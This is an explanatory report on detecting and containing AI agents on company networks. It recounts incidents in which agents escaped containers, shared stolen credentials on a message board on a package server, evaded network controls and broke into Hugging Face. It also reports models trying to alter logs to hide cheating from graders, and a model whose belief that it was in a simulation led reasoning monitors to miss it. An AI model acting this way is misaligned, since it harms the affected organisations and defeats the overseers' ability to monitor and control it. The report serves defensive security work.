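
The July attack gives some reason to expect that agents would fall for decoys. One agent found Hugging Face users' logins in a public dataset, checked that they worked, and posted them to the message board, where hundreds of other agents could pick them up. A fake login in the same dataset might have exposed the agents as soon as one of them tested it, a day before they obtained any of the company's confidential data. JadePuffer's agent also read and acted on text that someone had planted for it.

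Suspicion may protect an agent from decoys less well than it protects a person. In UK AISI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra usually wrote that its tool results were fabricated, yet it still delivered malicious code in almost a third of runs. This evidence is only suggestive, because the simulations did not test decoys on a real network. But an agent can examine far more material than a human intruder, and a capable one might recognise a poorly made decoy.

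Decoys would probably be less precise in a company that runs many agents of its own. The agent that copied every password on a Mac would have copied a decoy password too, without meaning to use it. Innocent activity would therefore often set off an alert for reading a decoy. An alert for trying to log in with one should remain fairly reliable, even when the agent has valid access to everything else.

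### An outsider's agent and a company's own

The warning signs designed for human intruders are based on the assumption that people work slowly. An outsider's agent works much faster, which makes it easier to detect, because thousands of requests a day from an administrator's account are hard to mistake for the administrator's own work. Responding quickly enough is harder. A company's own agent makes many requests as part of its normal work, so a high volume is not a warning sign.

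An employee's usual working hours are more useful for detecting outside agents than approved ones. If an agent logs in at three in the morning with the password of an employee who never works then, the login is as suspicious as a human thief's would be. But an approved agent may run all night, and if it acts through its owner's account, as AI tools commonly do, her usual hours no longer help analysts spot an intruder. Fishbein points out that suspicious activity the user didn't know about used to be a good sign that an attacker had taken over the machine. Analysts must now first find out whether the user's agent did it.

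Much the same applies to the assumption that one person uses each account from one place at a time. Hundreds of agents sharing a stolen login from many machines would create an obvious pattern, and Elastic lists a rule for access tokens used from several addresses. However, OpenAI had given its own agents a shared login for the package server, so simultaneous use from many sandboxes was normal and the same rule might not have flagged it.

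Detection that assumes people have stable habits can still catch an outsider who has stolen an employee's account. An agent using that account to explore an unfamiliar network will probably behave even less like its owner than a careful human thief would. But a company's own general-purpose agent has no comparable habits. It may write software in the morning, search a database in the afternoon, and change tools whenever one fails, as in the Python example. A baseline of normal behavior broad enough to include all of this would also include a lot of misconduct.

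Agents most undermine the assumption that software without a person behind it is predictable. CISA's advice to define what each automated system should touch is still good for ordinary programs that an outsider takes over. Hugging Face's data-processing programs, for example, had a narrow job that didn't include starting a command shell. But an organisation that defined its own agent's job so narrowly would lose much of the reason for having one.

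It may be easier to define what the services around the agent should do. OpenAI's package server was meant to distribute software, but agents had begun writing files to it by 20 April, three weeks before the first message. A rule against unexpected writes might have caught the board early, whatever the agents' reasons. But someone would have had to anticipate the misuse, or at least record what the server was for.

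Defenders can no longer count on an intruder's limited attention to make it overlook something, because an agent can read every file it reaches. But agents still lose track of what they have done, repeat themselves and abandon their working files, as the July agents did, so threat hunters should still find plenty of forgotten traces in an outsider's intrusion. A company's own agent is easier to investigate in principle, because the company can keep a complete record of what it did.

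Defenders' limited attention is a smaller obstacle now that models can do the first sorting of alerts. Intezer's system automatically closed 81.7% of the AI-related alerts and passed only 5.4% to a human analyst. Nobody normally looks at the closed alerts, though, so a mistake there may stay hidden. Faster sorting also wouldn't have helped at OpenAI on 27 June, when people had already understood the alert and only had to decide whether to stop the test.

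### Monitoring an agent's reasoning

A company can read its own agent's instructions, tool calls and often its written reasoning, which it can't do with an outsider's agent. OpenAI estimates that its current system for monitoring reasoning would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face. It also reports that a second model reviewing the agents' tool calls would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested. OpenAI built the monitors and made these judgements after the fact, so they have the same weakness as Elastic's mapping, but they are at least based on the real transcripts.

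Anthropic got more mixed results when it tested several monitors on its first three incidents. The new monitors that can block an action as it happens caught this kind of behaviour reliably. The system that reviews actions in Claude Code's automatic mode would have blocked two of the three.

Another new set of monitors, which read the model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 case altogether. The model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, which led the monitors to classify its actions as causing no real harm. OpenAI's responders made a similar mistake in June when they accepted that an alarming event was only part of a test.

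Records of an agent's behaviour may also need protection from the agent. OpenAI found that its models sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs to hide cheating from automated graders, though none of the attempts it saw changed the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately used. In their independent investigation, METR and Redwood Research also found that agents had tried to tamper with logs. Human employees can tamper with logs too, but few have access to the credentials for their company's monitoring sensors, as OpenAI's agents did on 19 July.

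## Does it help to remove the tools and credentials an agent could use?

Removing tools and credentials helps, mostly by limiting how far an agent can get. It is less effective at stopping the agent from finding an unplanned use for whatever is left. It also avoids the main difficulty of detection, since nobody has to judge whether a login is suspicious if the agent never had the password. But agents are useful largely because they have a shell, a package installer and network access, so each removal may prevent some useful work.

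### What each measure takes away

CISA's 2024 guide to living off the land also covers hardening, which means setting up systems so that an intruder has less to work with. The table applies the guide's main hardening measures to agents and adds separate credentials, because OpenAI's agents had shared a login.

| Measure | What it takes away | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Uninstall software a machine doesn't need | Tools an agent could repurpose | Tools the job needs, and any the agent can write |
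| Permit only listed programs | Programs outside the list | Every function of the listed programs |
| Issue narrow, short-lived credentials | Access to other data, and access after the job ends | Whatever the credential opens while it lasts |
| Give each agent its own credential | Doubt about which agent acted, and the need to cut off all agents to stop one | Each agent's own access |
| Limit outbound connections | Direct routes to the internet | Permitted sites, and services that pass requests on |
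| Separate shared services | Places where agents can meet, and routes between networks | Flaws within each part |

CISA advises organisations to choose a small set of administration tools and to block all others or raise an alert when someone uses them. Its red teams often found that every user could access built-in tools. A list of permitted programs also makes monitoring easier because it narrows the range of normal activity. CISA recommends giving administrators high-level privileges only for the tasks and hours that require them, and denying databases and other back-end servers internet access by default. It also warns against permitting every address that belongs to a cloud company, because intruders can rent those addresses. CISA does not call any of these measures foolproof and says they work best in combination.

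Limiting an agent's credentials probably matters more than uninstalling tools, which the agent can often replace with its own code. A credential that opened only the sales table would have kept the retailer's agent away from the shop names. In OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face break-in, one agent took a temporary login from a production machine and could read information about that machine but little else. Another took a login that let it read the key to Hugging Face's cluster-access system, and used that key to list about 54 destinations and view the inventory of a whole cluster.

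Short-lived credentials help only if intruders can't make new ones. Agents that obtained the signing key for OpenAI's package server could issue themselves a new administrator login whenever they needed one, so the expiry date on each login made little difference.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI says its controls before the incident "balanced security and utility" based on how it understood the threat at the time.

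It made its first changes on 5 and 6 July, before the Hugging Face break-in. It withdrew the shared login, blocked the known routes to administrator access, and restricted the kinds of request agents could send to the package server. But the server could still reach the internet and let agents write to it, and by the end of 8 July they were back online and had a new message board. They did not become administrators again until 13 July, when they used a new flaw.

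From 20 July, OpenAI imposed much stricter controls. It denied all outbound connections at first, removed the package server from the research environment, and required agents' code to run in small virtual machines. Each virtual machine has its own kernel, the core of an operating system, whereas the containers that many sandboxes use share their host machine's kernel. On 19 July, agents had escaped from one of the package server's containers through a publicly known kernel flaw.

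OpenAI's longer-term plan restores some access case by case. High-risk work gets no direct or indirect internet connection, only a service that supplies stored copies of web content. Other research may get live web access through the same service if OpenAI approves it. Two separate sets of network controls enforce these limits, one around the sandbox and one around the wider group of machines. OpenAI is also developing tools that use its own models to attack the set-up regularly, because ordinary changes can reopen a gap unnoticed.

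### What one coding task needs

*Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) works through a typical coding job in which a developer asks an agent to rename a function in a shopping-cart program without changing what it does. The agent has to read and edit one source file and run the project's development tools. A file in the project also contains an instruction to upload an archive to an outside machine. To follow it, the agent would also need permission to read the archive, run a file-transfer program, and connect to the machine.

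Aletheia, the researchers' testing system, removes one permission at a time, repeats the job from the same starting point and runs the same tests on the result. If the program still passes, the job didn't need that permission. Renaming the function needs none of the three permissions.

An agent renaming a function doesn't need a package installer, a stored credential or an internet connection if the project's libraries are already in place. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) sorts permissions into three tiers: looking at files, editing and testing inside a sandbox, and full access to networks, credentials and publishing. Renaming a function needs only the middle tier, and a person should approve anything in the top one. If the libraries are missing, the agent could have network access while it installs them and lose it before running any untrusted code. *Sandlock* (2026) describes a sandbox that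 can enforce this change in access.

Shi and colleagues built Aletheia to find malicious instruction files. In their test, it flagged all 314 malicious files and three of 85 harmless ones, at about 22 cents per file. But its result applies to only one job. If the developer next asks for a new payment library, the agent needs the installer and the network again, so the owner has to change the permissions between jobs or leave the wider set in place.

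Many owners will probably leave the wider set of tools and credentials in place, since even basic sandboxing is not universal. Among the coding agents that *Harness Engineering* (2026) compares, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI include a sandbox, Claude Code's is optional, and OpenCode relies only on permission rules.

### What the restrictions cost

In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) measured how much less work agents complete under ordinary company restrictions. They gave 12 models, each in a coding harness, 89 tasks under three sets of rules. Under the loosest rules, the agent was an administrator of its own machine and had open internet access. The middle set removed only the administrator rights. The strictest also made most of the file system read-only and limited connections to a fixed list of sites. Seven tasks were impossible under the strictest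 rules, and the table shows how runs of the other 82 ended.

| Rules | Succeeded | Ran out of time | Wrong solution | Stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 72.5% | 12.0% | 12.8% | 2.4% |
| No administrator rights | 66.9% | 14.5% | 15.5% | 2.6% |
| Strictest | 65.1% | 16.4% | 15.5% | 2.7% |

About three-quarters of the drop in success came from losing administrator rights. The further drop was small partly because the list of permitted sites had 205 entries, enough to supply nearly everything the tasks required. A much shorter list would probably reduce success more.

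Across all 89 tasks, the strictest rules lowered success by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points and raised the average cost per task by 16% to 167%, depending on the model. More than four-fifths of the extra failures in the table came from 32 tasks whose standard solution no longer worked. A company can therefore predict many of these failures before it runs an agent by checking whether its usual way of doing a job still works under the rules. Davidovich and colleagues work for Accomplish AI, which paid for the tests. They measured how the rules affected task success and spending, but not how much security the rules provide.

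Agents rarely gave up when the rules blocked them. The researchers read 200 restricted runs of two tasks and found that almost all the extra cost came from workarounds, such as building a blocked program from its source code. The rules allowed these workarounds. But OpenAI's agents first misused the package server when they could not get files their tasks required. Removing something a task needs could therefore make an agent more likely to break the rules, which matters if the remaining limits are weak.

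Telling a blocked agent what it may do instead seems to help. *APPA* (2026) describes a system that does this, and no attacks succeeded in its tests. When the researchers kept the blocks but removed the suggestions, one agent's success rate on simulated office work fell to 35%.

### Rules that fit the task

Fixed rules have to suit every job, so they are too strict for some and too loose for others. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows this with three coding scenarios, each in a harmless and a harmful version. In one, a developer asks an agent to copy a settings file into a project and later to publish the project. Both requests are normal, but if the file contains a private key, carrying out both leaks it.

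A fixed sandbox handled three of the six cases correctly, the same number as no protection. It let the key leak in one case and blocked a change the developer had asked for in another. A prototype that applied different rules to each tool call handled all six correctly, but it relied on someone having already supplied suitable rules. Adam and colleagues also expect users to switch off blanket restrictions as soon as they get in the way.

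*Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study from Google, demonstrates that a model can write rules for each task from the user's request. If a user asks an agent to refund whoever paid them last week, a simple list of permitted tools has to include the payment tool, so it permits any payment to anyone. Sapien's rules make the agent read the recent transactions first, then allow a payment only if the recipient and amount match one of them.

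Agents under these rules completed only a few percent fewer tasks than unrestricted agents. Tiffany and colleagues also checked whether the rules would permit each attack if an attacker fully controlled the agent. The rules would have blocked 93–95% of attacks in one benchmark and 62–85% in another with longer tasks. In the second benchmark, simple lists of permitted tools would have blocked about half as many attacks as the rules.

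*Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) tested restricting agents to the tools in a plan drawn from the user's request. The restriction prevented about 93% of the attacks that had succeeded without it, but at least 15% of ordinary tasks needed a tool that was not in the plan. The experiment replayed recordings of an older agent, so it couldn't show whether a live agent would find a way around a blocked step.

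*AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) checks system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system, for example to open a file or contact another machine. Preset rules settle the common requests, and a model judges whether the others are safe and necessary for the task. This can catch a tool that does more than its description mentions. Across 340 attacks, the share that succeeded fell from 99.4% to 10.6%. When there was no attack, the agent completed about as many tasks with the checks as without them (72.9% against 71.5%). Joos and Pradel also tested six other defences. Only one stopped a similar share of attacks, and with it the agent completed only about 1% of its tasks.

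The tests of Sapien, AgentBouncer and the plan-based limit all involved attackers, whereas OpenAI's agents misused their tools with no attacker involved. A firm limit on what an agent can do should work regardless of why the agent acts, but a model that judges requests may be easier to mislead. AgentBouncer's model reads the agent's explanation for each tool call, so a false explanation might mislead it, as Mythos 5's reasoning misled some of Anthropic's monitors.

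### Uses that nobody listed

The main objection to hardening is that defenders who inventory an agent's tools can't foresee every use of the ones they permit. The message boards on OpenAI's package server are an example of an unforeseen use.

*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes a more ordinary failure, found in tests that IBM researchers ran in 2025. The developers of a coding assistant had restricted it to a list of commands that left out those they considered dangerous. But several of the permitted programs had little-known functions that could start other programs, so the testers could run whatever they liked. The developers might have found the problem by checking their list against GTFOBins, which documents such functions. The catalogues would have helped much less in predicting the message board.

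The objection is right about inventories, but some limits work even if nobody foresees how an agent will use a particular tool. If an agent's network has no route to the internet, the agent can't reach the internet however it uses its tools. The IBM testers got as far as they did because no effective limits backed up the list. The assistant's container could connect to outside machines and reach cloud storage that held copies of other users' code. Blocking access to that storage would have kept them from reaching that code even after the list failed.

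Overlapping limits have to be independent to give this protection. On 9 July, an agent that had taken control of the virtual machine around its sandbox tried to reach the internet, and OpenAI's network controls stopped it. The agent then got out through the package server, which had its own route to the internet, so flaws in that one service were enough to get around the controls.

OpenAI now argues that each security goal needs several independent controls, so that agents would have to defeat all of them at once. But more layers also mean more settings to get wrong. Eykholt and colleagues found that the open-source agent OpenClaw has permission rules at several levels, with complicated rules about which takes priority, and warn that users may weaken its protection by mistake. The best outer layer is therefore probably a simple limit that applies to every task, such as no route to the internet,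 with the more detailed rules inside it.

The owner of a package server could give each run its own copy of the server, on a network with no route out. An agent might still find an unplanned use for its copy, but no other agent would see what it left there, and exploiting a flaw in the server would not get it onto the internet. The owner would have to run many more servers and bring in new packages through a separate process.
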